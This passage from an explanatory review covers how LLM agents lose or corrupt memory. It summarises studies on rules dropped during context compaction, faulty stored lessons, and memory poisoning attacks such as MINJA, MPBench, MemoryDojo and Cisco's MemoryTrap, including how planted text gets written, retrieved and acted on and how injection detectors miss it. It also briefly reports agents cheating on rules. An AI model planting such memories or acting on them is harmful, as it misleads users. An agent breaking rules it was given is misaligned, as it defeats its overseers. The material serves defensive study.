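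The first summary nevertheless omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary drops a rule, nothing in the process restates it. Some of the rise may reflect a changing mix of models, because most of the late summaries come from models that compact often. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

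The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules during compaction can't have started it. The cheating may instead have contributed to the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary.

Compaction did much less harm to the work itself. Compacting earlier or later barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the agents could reread their files and see what they had done. But on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction came earliest. With the full history saved to a file, its score dropped further, to about 0.24, so an agent that can open the lost text won't necessarily make good use of it.

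Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents, containing 269 instructions. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A research agent would face the same problem with an instruction such as "use only peer-reviewed sources". If compaction removed it, the final report could still be on topic, well written and fully cited, and the user might not notice the omission.

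*Lost in Context Compaction* reports much heavier losses. When Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories of chat, tool use and research, the summarisers kept only 17% of them on average. The summarisers were mostly smaller open models, and the user usually stated the instruction once, at the start of 100,000 tokens. The 81% that survived in real coding sessions also includes many descriptions of the product, which are easier to keep. But when Wang and colleagues tested 126 instructions from real software issues, no summariser kept more than 28.6%. Both studies found that instructions about how to work were among the most likely to be lost.

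### Faulty lessons that outlast a task

Errors last longer when an agent saves them in persistent memory. Many agents review a finished task, extract a general rule, and retrieve it for similar tasks. Suppose an agent answers a question about the current president of Namibia with one search and records the lesson "One search is enough for questions about heads of state". The agent has recorded the search accurately but drawn too broad a lesson from it. When a user later asks who succeeded Namibia's first president, the agent retrieves the lesson, finds Nujoma's name with one search, and stops before searching for his successor.

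Deleting the lesson may not solve the problem. The agent has also stored the trajectory in which it stopped early, and if nobody marked the answer as wrong, it may extract the same lesson again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction and write the cycle as:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e_j \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

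The old lesson $s_{\text{parent}}$ shapes a trajectory $e_j$. That trajectory joins the records $H$ from which the agent later extracts a new lesson, $s_{\text{candidate}}$. To break the cycle, someone would have to find the affected trajectories as well as the original lesson and any later copies.

The team compared agents that kept their extracted lessons with agents that discarded each lesson after using it for one task. Both kinds stored their trajectories. The tasks were household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table shows success on new tasks after ten rounds of learning.

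| Model and tasks | Lessons discarded | Lessons kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding lessons was better in all four cases. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout with stored lessons did slightly worse than a plain ReAct agent with no persistent memory, which scored 29.3%.

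Despite the paper's title, stored lessons usually helped, though less than stored trajectories did. Across nine combinations of model and task, agents that stored only lessons succeeded 49.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only trajectories and about 41% for the plain ReAct agent.

These results support keeping fewer lessons, but don't prove that errors led to more errors through the cycle. The direct evidence is an association between suspect lessons and later suspect lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou decided whether a lesson was suspect by how well the agent did on later tasks, and they acknowledge that this can't show the lesson caused the failures.

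### Copying a flawed solution

An agent can also reuse a past solution directly, without turning it into a general lesson. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a very similar output, which they call "experience-following". This helps if the stored solution is right, but if it is wrong, the agent repeats the error and stores the result, adding another copy that it can reuse in the next task.

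The experiments tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another predicted a safe path for a car, and the third identified attacks on a network. The agents began with 100 to 180 stored examples and followed one of four rules about what to add. The table gives accuracy for the hospital and network agents, and for the driving agent it gives the share of predicted paths that were close enough to the correct one.

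| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every result did worse than agents that stored nothing new, and the gap was clear on two of the tasks. To test whether errors in memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its earlier outputs with the correct paths. The agent with the corrected examples did better, and its lead over the agent that stored everything grew during the run. When they added noise to the starting examples, performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new.

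A stored solution can also be correct but unhelpful. A record answering "Who succeeded Namibia's first prime minister?" closely resembles a question about the country's first president, but doesn't help answer it. Xiong and colleagues call this "misaligned experience replay". They found that an agent could recover by tracking how well each record had worked and deleting the poor ones. When results were judged against known answers, this method raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks.

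### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A working agent has no correct answers to check its results against, so the obvious substitute is to have a language model review them. This helped a great deal with hospital records (third row of the table), but on driving the agent did worse with model-approved additions to its memory than with no additions. Using the model to decide what to delete was even riskier. Accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1% because the model had too little knowledge of the task and sometimes removed useful examples.

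Review works best when the reviewer's mistakes differ from the agent's. Suppose 20% of an agent's notes are false. If the reviewer misses one false note in five, 4% of all the notes are false but pass review. If the reviewer shares most of the agent's mistaken beliefs and misses four in five, that share rises to 16%, and the agent may trust those false notes more because they passed.

A model that wrongly remembers Geingob as Namibia's first president is likely to approve its own note saying so. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without an outside signal. The model could get that signal from an official list of presidents, but not from rereading its note.

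### Whether an agent can leave the path that memory set

*The Compliance Trap* examines whether a wrong memory changes what an agent does, whether the change persists through the task, and whether the agent can recover. Chen and colleagues gave web-browsing agents a short passage of advice that looked like a lesson from a past task. The advice was helpful (correct), conflicting (plausible but wrong for the task), or irrelevant (taken from another task on the same website).

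One task was to review a product in an online shop. The helpful advice was to open the product's page and use the review form there. The conflicting advice was to use "My Reviews" in the account dashboard, with a warning that the form on the product page often failed to load. Some agents saw the advice only at the first step, some at every step, and some from the third step on. Chen and colleagues also ran each task without memory, to compare the trajectories.

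The first test used 77 tasks from WebArena, a collection of realistic websites. The conflicting advice was available at every step, and a language model judged whether the agent's first action followed it. The last two columns cover only the tasks where that action followed the advice.

| Model | Followed the advice | Success without memory | Success with conflicting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
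| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

All five models followed the advice about equally often and ended with low success rates, so the more capable models' success rates fell further. This is the "compliance trap" of the title. Only the drops for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B were statistically significant. The measured drops may also be inflated, because the team chose tasks whose outcomes had changed when Qwen models received a memory.

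MemTrapBench is a set of 231 browser tasks that typically take 15 steps, each with a correct path and a tempting wrong one. Conflicting advice at every step cut success from 32.9% to 6.9% for Gemini-3-Flash, from 22.5% to 1.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 10.8% to 1.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. Irrelevant advice changed success by less than three percentage points, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drops.

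The claim that stronger agents suffer more depends on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as a share of each agent's original successes. Gemini-3-Flash lost the most percentage points, but it started with the highest success rate. It lost 79% of its successes, while the other three models on MemTrapBench lost between 88% and 94%. The claim that models comply equally often at the first step is also based only on WebArena. On MemTrapBench, conflicting advice changed the first action in fewer than 8% of runs for the three open models, and it took effect later, when the agent reached the relevant page.

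To test recovery, Chen and colleagues took runs in which memory had changed the agent's actions and checked whether those actions ever matched the no-memory run again. On WebArena, with conflicting advice at every step, they did in about 13% of runs for the two Qwen models and just over 31% for the two Gemma models. (The main text's range for Qwen, 7% to 15%, differs slightly from the appendix.) With helpful advice, the rate rose to 28% and 40% for the Qwen models and fell slightly for the Gemma models.

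Recovery looked far more common on MemTrapBench, but it rarely saved the task.

| Model | Returned to its no-memory actions | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 45.0% | 1.3% |

*The Compliance Trap* attributes the gap to early actions that the agent couldn't undo, such as submitting the wrong form. The measure probably explains part of the gap too, because an agent that returns to the actions it took without memory isn't necessarily on a correct path. These models failed more than three-quarters of the tasks without memory. The wrong advice also stayed in view throughout, so an agent that left the bad path could be drawn back to it. On WebArena, Qwen3.5-27B did significantly worse when it saw the conflicting advice at every step than when it saw it only once.

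In some MemTrapBench tasks, the website returned an explicit error, which is the kind of outside signal that self-review lacks, but the memory told the agent to ignore it. Success still fell by 4 to 25 points, depending on the model. Across the whole set of tasks, adding a warning to "verify before acting" reduced Qwen3.5-27B's loss from conflicting advice by 17 points, but also reduced its gain from helpful advice by 11 points. This suggests that the agent had become warier of memory in general and no better at telling good advice from bad.

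The researchers wrote the WebArena advice by hand, and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the MemTrapBench advice to be wrong in a way the agent could act on. The results therefore show how a bad memory can affect an agent that retrieves it, but not how often agents write one. With memories generated from agents' own runs on 684 WebArena tasks, success changed little on average, falling by 1.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and rising by 1.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. Serious damage on some tasks could still have been offset by gains on others.

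## How attackers plant false memories

The agents in *The Compliance Trap* went wrong because researchers had put bad advice directly into their memory. Attackers usually lack that access, so they must get the agent to take in false content during its normal work. What they need access to and how long the damage lasts depend on the target.

| Target | What the attacker must reach | How long the effect lasts |
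|---|---|---|
| Shared document collection | A source that feeds the collection, such as a public web page | Until someone removes the document |
| Working memory | Something the agent reads during one task, such as an email or a tool's output | Until the session ends or compaction drops the text |
| Persistent memory | Something the agent reads and then saves | Across sessions, until someone deletes the record and any copies |

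One false page can corrupt a shared document collection, an agent's working memory and its long-term memory. Suppose a company's document collection takes in a page that wrongly names Geingob as Namibia's first president. Any employee whose search returns the page may get a wrong answer. When an agent opens the page, the false name enters its working memory for that task. If the agent also saves the name to long-term memory as a useful fact, the error stays there even after someone corrects the page.

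Research on these attacks began with document collections. PoisonedRAG (2024) corrupted a system's knowledge by adding malicious documents to the collection it searched, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). AgentPoison (2024) extended the idea to agents' own memory. Its planted records took effect when a later request contained a particular trigger, but the attacker had to write those records into memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers often don't have this access. Most later work therefore studies how an outsider could get the agent to write the false record itself.

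### Retrieved text that works as an instruction

A planted document can contain a false fact, an instruction, or both. A false fact misleads the agent the same way an honest mistake on a web page would. An instruction works through prompt injection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to two limits of language models, which receive instructions and data as one body of text and can't reliably tell which source a sentence came from.

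In ordinary RAG, planted text usually leads to a bad answer. A retrieval agent may also base its next query or tool call on that text, so a single page can redirect the rest of the task. Reading more pages increases the risk. If one page in a hundred contained planted text, an agent that read five random pages would encounter some about 5% of the time, and one that read twenty would do so about 18% of the time.

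An injection that affects only working memory ends with the session, so the attacker has to reach the agent again to repeat it. Persistent memory removes that limit. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without persistent memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might also leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its working memory.

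### Write, retrieve, use

To affect a later session, planted content has to pass three stages. The agent's memory system must write it, a later request must retrieve it, and the agent must act on it. Yang and colleagues express the first two stages as:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t) \qquad\qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $t$ counts sessions, whereas in the earlier formal model it counted steps within one task. $M_t$ is persistent memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the record of everything that happened in that session. The update rule $U$ is whatever the memory system does when it saves, such as extracting facts or merging new notes with old ones. When the user makes a request $x_t$, the retrieval rule $\rho$ selects the stored text $c_t$, which the agent reads together with the request.

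If an agent reads the false page about Geingob in its first session, the page is part of $\tau_1$, so $U$ may store the name in $M_1$. When $x_2$ is another question about Namibian presidents, $\rho$ may return the stored name, even though the attacker has done nothing since publishing the page.

Let $W$ mean that the system writes the planted content, $R$ that it retrieves the content for a later request, and $A$ that the agent acts on it. The chance of success on that request is:

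$$P(\text{success}) = P(W) \times P(R \mid W) \times P(A \mid W, R)$$

If the probabilities of writing, retrieving and acting on planted content are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.24. The product alone doesn't show which stage stopped the other attempts. A system that writes planted content only 30% of the time, but always retrieves it and acts on it 80% of the time, has the same product. It would benefit most from more caution about what it retrieves. A system with a probability of about 90% at each of the first two stages, but only 30% at the last, also has a product of about 0.24. It would benefit most from stricter rules about what it saves.

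The product covers only one later request, but the agent can retrieve and use a stored record in any later request. In the first example, it does so with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per request. If requests are independent, the chance that the attack succeeds at least once in five requests is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 0.55. This chance can't exceed 0.6, the probability that the system writes the record, because the agent can't retrieve a record that was never written.

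The stages also interfere with each other, so multiplying rates from separate tests can mislead. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier attacks on four open-source memory systems. Rewording the planted text to make it easier to retrieve lowered the share that the systems saved from 59.4% to 47.3%. Later requests retrieved the text 93.1% of the time when the team placed it directly in memory, but 77.9% of the time after the memory systems had processed it. A memory system that summarises or rewrites what it saves thus gives some accidental protection, since it can remove the words that would have matched a later request.

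### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues examine how agents come to write planted content in the first place. They identify four "write channels":

- **An explicit instruction.** Text tells the agent to save something, and it does.
- **A standing policy.** The system prompt asks the agent to save relevant or useful information, and the model judges that the planted content qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The agent condenses a long session into persistent memory, and the planted content survives in the summary.
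- **Experience turned into procedure.** The agent converts a finished task into reusable steps, including any step that planted content introduced.

Only the first channel requires text that looks like a command. In the other three, the model selects what to store without being told to, which is also how accidental errors get into memory.

The study lists nine weaknesses that open these channels. Two are the limits of the model described above. Another two lie in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and don't tell the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources during compaction. The remaining five are in the surrounding software:

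- It doesn't check content between the decision to save and the saving.
- It mixes all sources in one working memory.
- It lets outside content influence when compaction happens.
- It doesn't check new procedures.
- It can reinforce a bad procedure each time the agent uses it without an error.

Some of these nine weaknesses overlap. Dash and colleagues call the missing check on procedures "structurally equivalent" to the missing check on other memories, so where the weaknesses lie matters more than how many there are.

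### What MPBench measured

To measure the danger, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases in seven areas of work, including email, web browsing and calendars. In each case, an agent does an ordinary task that exposes it to planted content. A language model acting as a judge then checks the agent's persistent memory for the attacker's instruction. If the instruction is there, a new session begins with a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the instruction.

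The team tested two agents, the personal assistant OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES. Both ran on gpt-oss-120b with their default settings. The table covers the six classes of attack. "Written" is the share of cases in which the content reached memory, and "then used" is the share of those cases in which it affected the later session. The "overall" columns show the product of the two.

| Planted content | OpenClaw written | Then used | Overall | HERMES written | Then used | Overall |
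|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to save | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| A command that waits for the user's reply | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| A repeated claim, aimed at compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| A false fact that looks routine | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| A false record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| A harmful step in a procedure | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

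The cells are blank because OpenClaw doesn't turn tasks into procedures. An overall success rate can hide which stage stopped an attack. In OpenClaw's first two rows, direct and delayed commands succeeded almost equally often, but OpenClaw usually declined to write the direct commands to memory and usually failed to act on the delayed ones.

HERMES wrote planted content about twice as often as OpenClaw, but its overall rate, averaged over the classes, was about eight times as high (roughly 43% against 5%). Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. First, HERMES has a looser policy on what to save and compacts its memory sooner. Second, it loads persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only if the agent decides to search for it. Both agents ran on the same model, so the software around it must account for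 most of the difference, but with only two agents, the test can't show how much each design choice contributed.

The study's second measurement, "retrieval success rate", covers both retrieval and use. A low figure for OpenClaw could mean that the agent never looked in its memory, or that it looked and ignored what it found. Making OpenClaw search its memory more often would be riskier in the first case, because the agent might act on the false memories it finds.

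The cases are also artificial. A language model generated them. In areas such as email and web browsing, the planted content arrived as a labelled block of outside data, which the agent had instructions not to trust. Real content would come through a tool, without such a clear warning. The rates could therefore be higher or lower in practice, and they could also change with a different model.

### Why injection detectors miss these attacks

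Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing defences against prompt injection also stop memory poisoning, which arrives in the same documents. They ran the tools on the planted content and on harmless examples, and grouped the attacks by "signal strength". The first three classes in the table are strong-signal attacks, which contain recognisable commands or patterns. The other three are weak-signal attacks, which read like ordinary facts or work records.

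| Tool | Attacks detected | False alarms | Strong-signal detected | Weak-signal detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

With a 70-billion-parameter model as its judge, PromptArmor did best but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. A detector that looks for commands will find little to flag in a document that states a false company policy in the same tone as a real one, and telling the two apart requires knowing the real policy.

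Retraining on memory attacks clearly improved two of the tools, although the study concludes that it doesn't meaningfully help. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18.3% to 46.7%, and CommandSans cut its false alarms from 45.0% to 8.7% while detecting more attacks. PromptArmor got slightly worse. But no tool, retrained or not, caught even half of the weak-signal attacks.

These figures measure only detection, and an attack that goes undetected can still fail. OpenClaw wrote only 8% of routine-looking false facts to memory, so many attacks that got past a detector would have failed there. HERMES wrote between 58% and 73% of the weak-signal content, so a missed attack would matter much more there.

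*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that uses several tasks and stored experiences, each of which looks harmless on its own. Such attacks may leave no single document for a detector to catch.

### The same poison in five memory systems

MPBench varies the attack and compares two agents, whereas *MemoryDojo* varies the memory system and follows the planted content through many later sessions. Yang and colleagues joined existing test tasks into 155 sequences, and the tasks in each sequence shared one memory. In 93 of the sequences, each 3 to 35 sessions long, all the tasks came from one area (office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack). The attacker could add text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and had no further contact with the agent.

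The team tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model. A-MEM stores linked notes, and Graphiti stores a graph of relations between people and things. Letta has a layered memory with a core that is always in view. Mem0 stores a list of extracted facts, and Memora links facts to the episodes they came from. The table shows the results for the single-area sequences. Its last column gives the results of a repeat test using text that another model had tuned for each memory system.

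| Memory system | Written | Retrieved on later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on, all later tasks | Same, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

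The retrieval column covers all later tasks, including those in runs where the system never wrote the content. Multiplying it by the next column therefore gives the overall rate without a separate factor for writing. For A-MEM, the overall rate is 0.898 × 0.234 = 0.21.

Graphiti and Mem0 have almost the same overall rate for different reasons. Graphiti nearly always stored the planted content but returned it on only a third of later tasks. In one inspected banking run, it had stored the text word for word, but its searches returned relations between facts instead of the text. Mem0 failed to store the content in about two-fifths of runs, probably because it keeps only short extracted facts. When it did store the content, it seems to have returned it on roughly nine in ten later tasks.

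Tuning raised Mem0's overall rate from 7.9% to 21.0% because Mem0 stored more of the content and the agent acted on it more often. Graphiti's rate barely moved because retrieval still failed about as often. Letta went from the middle of the table to the top, mainly because the agent acted on 64.1% of what it retrieved, up from 23.6%.

Tuning often made the attacker's text less effective in the session where the agent first read it. With Mem0, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in that session in 21.0% of runs before tuning and 9.7% after. With Graphiti, the rate fell from 23.1% to 4.3%. A test limited to the first session would have rated the tuned attacks as weaker, although they did more damage later.

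### Copies that outlast the original

Yang and colleagues also recorded whether a later session retrieved the original planted record (persistence), a newer record with the same content (propagation), or both. Propagation can happen when the agent retrieves the planted content, acts on it, and saves an account of what it did. The new record then looks like a precedent for repeating the action, much as a faulty lesson can shape trajectories that produce the same lesson again.

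Before tuning, newer copies appeared in 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained planted content, depending on the memory system. After tuning, they appeared in 37% to 63%. Deleting the original record would therefore leave many agents with a working copy. More successful attacks also create more copies, so the association between the two doesn't show that copies make the agent more likely to act.

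The attacks were concentrated in a few runs. With Letta, the agent acted on the untuned content in 15.3% of later tasks, but these tasks all fell within 16.7% of runs. Every run had at least two later tasks, so if each task had carried an independent 15.3% risk, at least 28% of runs would have been affected. Instead, the agent went wrong repeatedly in the affected runs. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to what a user can expect once a planted record starts to influence the agent.

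### Whether a full memory protects the agent

Most of these tests began with an empty memory, which gives planted content little competition. Yang and colleagues therefore ran 31 sequences that mixed the four areas, after first filling memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation. The attack succeeded less often than in the same sequences without the added history:

| Memory system | Retrieved on later tasks | Acted on, all later tasks | Runs with at least one attack | Questions about the old conversations answered correctly |
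|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% | 76.9% |
| Graphiti | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% | 70.2% |
| Letta | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 65.2% |
| Mem0 | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% | 64.4% |
| Memora | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% | 75.0% |

Letta's attack rate fell to zero, possibly because the older conversations kept the planted content out of its core memory. The per-task rates for Memora and A-MEM were small, but the sequences averaged about 22 sessions, and nearly half of Memora's runs contained at least one attack.

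The two systems that answered the most questions about old conversations were also the easiest to poison. This agrees with Dash and colleagues' view that the features that make memory useful also make it vulnerable, though five systems are too few to establish a rule. The trade-off isn't strict either, since Graphiti remembered more than Letta or Mem0 but had the second-lowest attack rate.

### MINJA and its critics

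MINJA is an attack that Dong and colleagues designed for agents whose users share one memory. The main dispute about it is also over the effect of a filled memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions. In the medical tests, the attacker's questions lead the agent to work through a false link between two patients, and the agent saves that work as an example. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example, imitates it, and looks up the second patient's data.

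Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, online shopping and general questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced and stored the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim triggered it. The trigger rate ranged from 57.0% on MIMIC-III, a database of patient records, to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

The memories in these tests were small. The health-record agent started with four harmless records. It then received 15 attack questions mixed with 50 harmless ones and saved all the results, so planted records made up at least a fifth of its memory. None of the 50 harmless questions mentioned the targeted patient, so the memory held few other relevant records when someone asked about that patient.

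Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-record agent with a more realistic memory. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When it already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. They conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out in a hospital system with millions of records.

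The drop is large, but the test was narrow. It used one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. In the main comparison the attacker sent two messages, while Dong and colleagues used 15 questions. The agent also chose records by counting the character changes needed to turn one question into another, whereas MINJA's agents compared meanings. Character matching favours records that contain only the victim's number over records that mention two patients, so the retrieval method may have caused part of the drop.

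When Sunil and colleagues let the agent retrieve ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% with GPT-4o mini and 27% with Llama. The attacker had sent four messages by then, and four planted records plus six legitimate ones make ten, so the GPT agent was probably reading its whole memory. An agent that retrieves ten records from a store of millions can't do that. The attack's success then depends on how many legitimate records resemble the victim's question more closely than the planted ones do.

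Dong and colleagues' own results support this. As the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The decline was small on a second medical database (95.6% to 88.9%) and almost absent in the shopping test. The researchers suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar, so harmless records about other patients crowded out the planted ones.

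Zang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a large memory isn't enough to stop these attacks. They filled each agent's memory with 1,000 harmless records, including the correct answers to the test questions. When they adapted MINJA to work through outside content, it still changed the agent's behaviour in 48.2% of cases. Their own attack, which they tuned jointly for getting false memories written, retrieved and used, did so in 73.4%. Without an attack, the figure was 0.35%. These averages cover 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, all running on GPT-5.4.

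The size of the memory therefore doesn't settle the dispute. Sunil and colleagues show that MINJA's main reported results depend on weak competition, while Zang and colleagues show that an attacker who prepares for competition can often succeed. MINJA's need for shared memory is a clearer limitation. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account or reach the agent through something it reads.

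### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, without having to persuade the model to save anything. The agent keeps notes about a user's projects in memory files. In the version Cisco tested, the first 200 lines of these files went straight into the system prompt, which the model treats as highly authoritative.

The attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up an untrusted software project. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. Installing a package can run code on the user's machine, and this code rewrote the agent's memory files for every project. It also changed the agent's settings so that the effect persisted across new sessions and restarts, even with automatic memory switched off.

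In the demonstration, Cisco asked the poisoned agent where to store a secret key for an online service. The agent recommended putting it directly in a source file that other people could see, argued against the usual safer methods, and gave no warning. The code handled the write stage and the system prompt handled retrieval, so the attack depended only on the model acting on what it read.

As of version 2.1.50, Anthropic no longer puts user memories in the system prompt. This gives a poisoned memory less authority, but it doesn't stop malicious code from editing the files. According to Cisco, Anthropic holds that the agent fully trusts the user of the machine, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. There is a good argument for this, since code that can rewrite memory files can usually steal the key itself. Poisoning memory still gives the attacker a lasting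 and less visible way to give the user bad advice through a tool they trust.

The name MemoryTrap appears in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software security organisation OWASP. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco says that a single poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). Cisco's technical account demonstrates spread across sessions and projects, but mentions spread to colleagues only as something an attacker could cause.

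### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

MemoryTrap was a demonstration by researchers, but the best evidence that others have tried to plant memories comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law.

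The links typically sat behind a button for summarising a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the prompt contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners could install. Promoters described these tools as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

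All the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. The likely harm is biased advice. A research agent with such a memory might repeatedly cite one company's health articles, and the user would see accurate citations without knowing why the agent had chosen them. Microsoft also warns that if an assistant trusts a whole website, it may also trust strangers' comments on it.

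The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the request. Microsoft shows a successful example with a fictional website, but adds that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked. Its account of a finance chief who signs a large contract on biased advice is hypothetical. The links also arrived as requests from the user, so they provide little evidence of how often agents pick up planted memories from the pages they retrieve.

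Dash and colleagues list further "real-world incidents" involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. The reports they cite come from a security blog and a security company's research team, and seem to describe cases where researchers successfully attacked real products. They are good evidence that the products were vulnerable, but not that criminals have used the method.

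## Evaluating the path and the memory as well as the answer

An agent that searches badly or has a false memory can still give a correct answer, so a test that scores only the answer does not detect either problem. The table shows an invented run on the Namibia question in which two mistakes cancel out.

| Step | Action | Tokens retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "first leader of Namibia" and get passages on Geingob, the first prime minister | 500 |
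| 2 | Note "First president: Geingob" | – |
| 3 | Search "Geingob president succeeded" | 500 |
| 4 | Open a page stating that Geingob succeeded Pohamba in 2015 | 1,000 |
| 5 | Misread the page and note "Pohamba succeeded Geingob" | – |
| 6 | Search "Hifikepunye Pohamba" | 500 |
| 7 | Open his biography, which states that he succeeded Sam Nujoma, the first president | 1,000 |
| 8 | Note "Pohamba was president from 2005 to 2015" | – |
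| 9 | Repeat the search from step 6 | 500 |
| 10 | Stop and answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba" | – |

The answer earns full marks, but the agent misidentified the first president and then reversed the order of two presidents. If it saves its notes, it may tell the next user that Pohamba succeeded Geingob, when in fact Nangolo Mbumba did.

### Three layers of evaluation

Mishra and colleagues propose evaluating an agent at three levels:

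- **Components.** The tester checks each part separately: whether the planner splits the task sensibly, whether the retriever finds the right documents, and whether tool calls have the right parameters.
- **Trajectory.** The tester checks whether the steps fit together, whether the agent adapts to what its tools return, and whether its memory stays consistent.
- **Whole system.** The tester checks whether the agent completed the task, whether the answer agrees with the retrieved text, and how much time and money the run took.

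In the run above, a component test would show little wrong with the search engine, which returned good matches for poor queries. A trajectory test could detect the misreading at step 5 and the repeated search at step 9. A system test would record a correct answer and 4,000 retrieved tokens.

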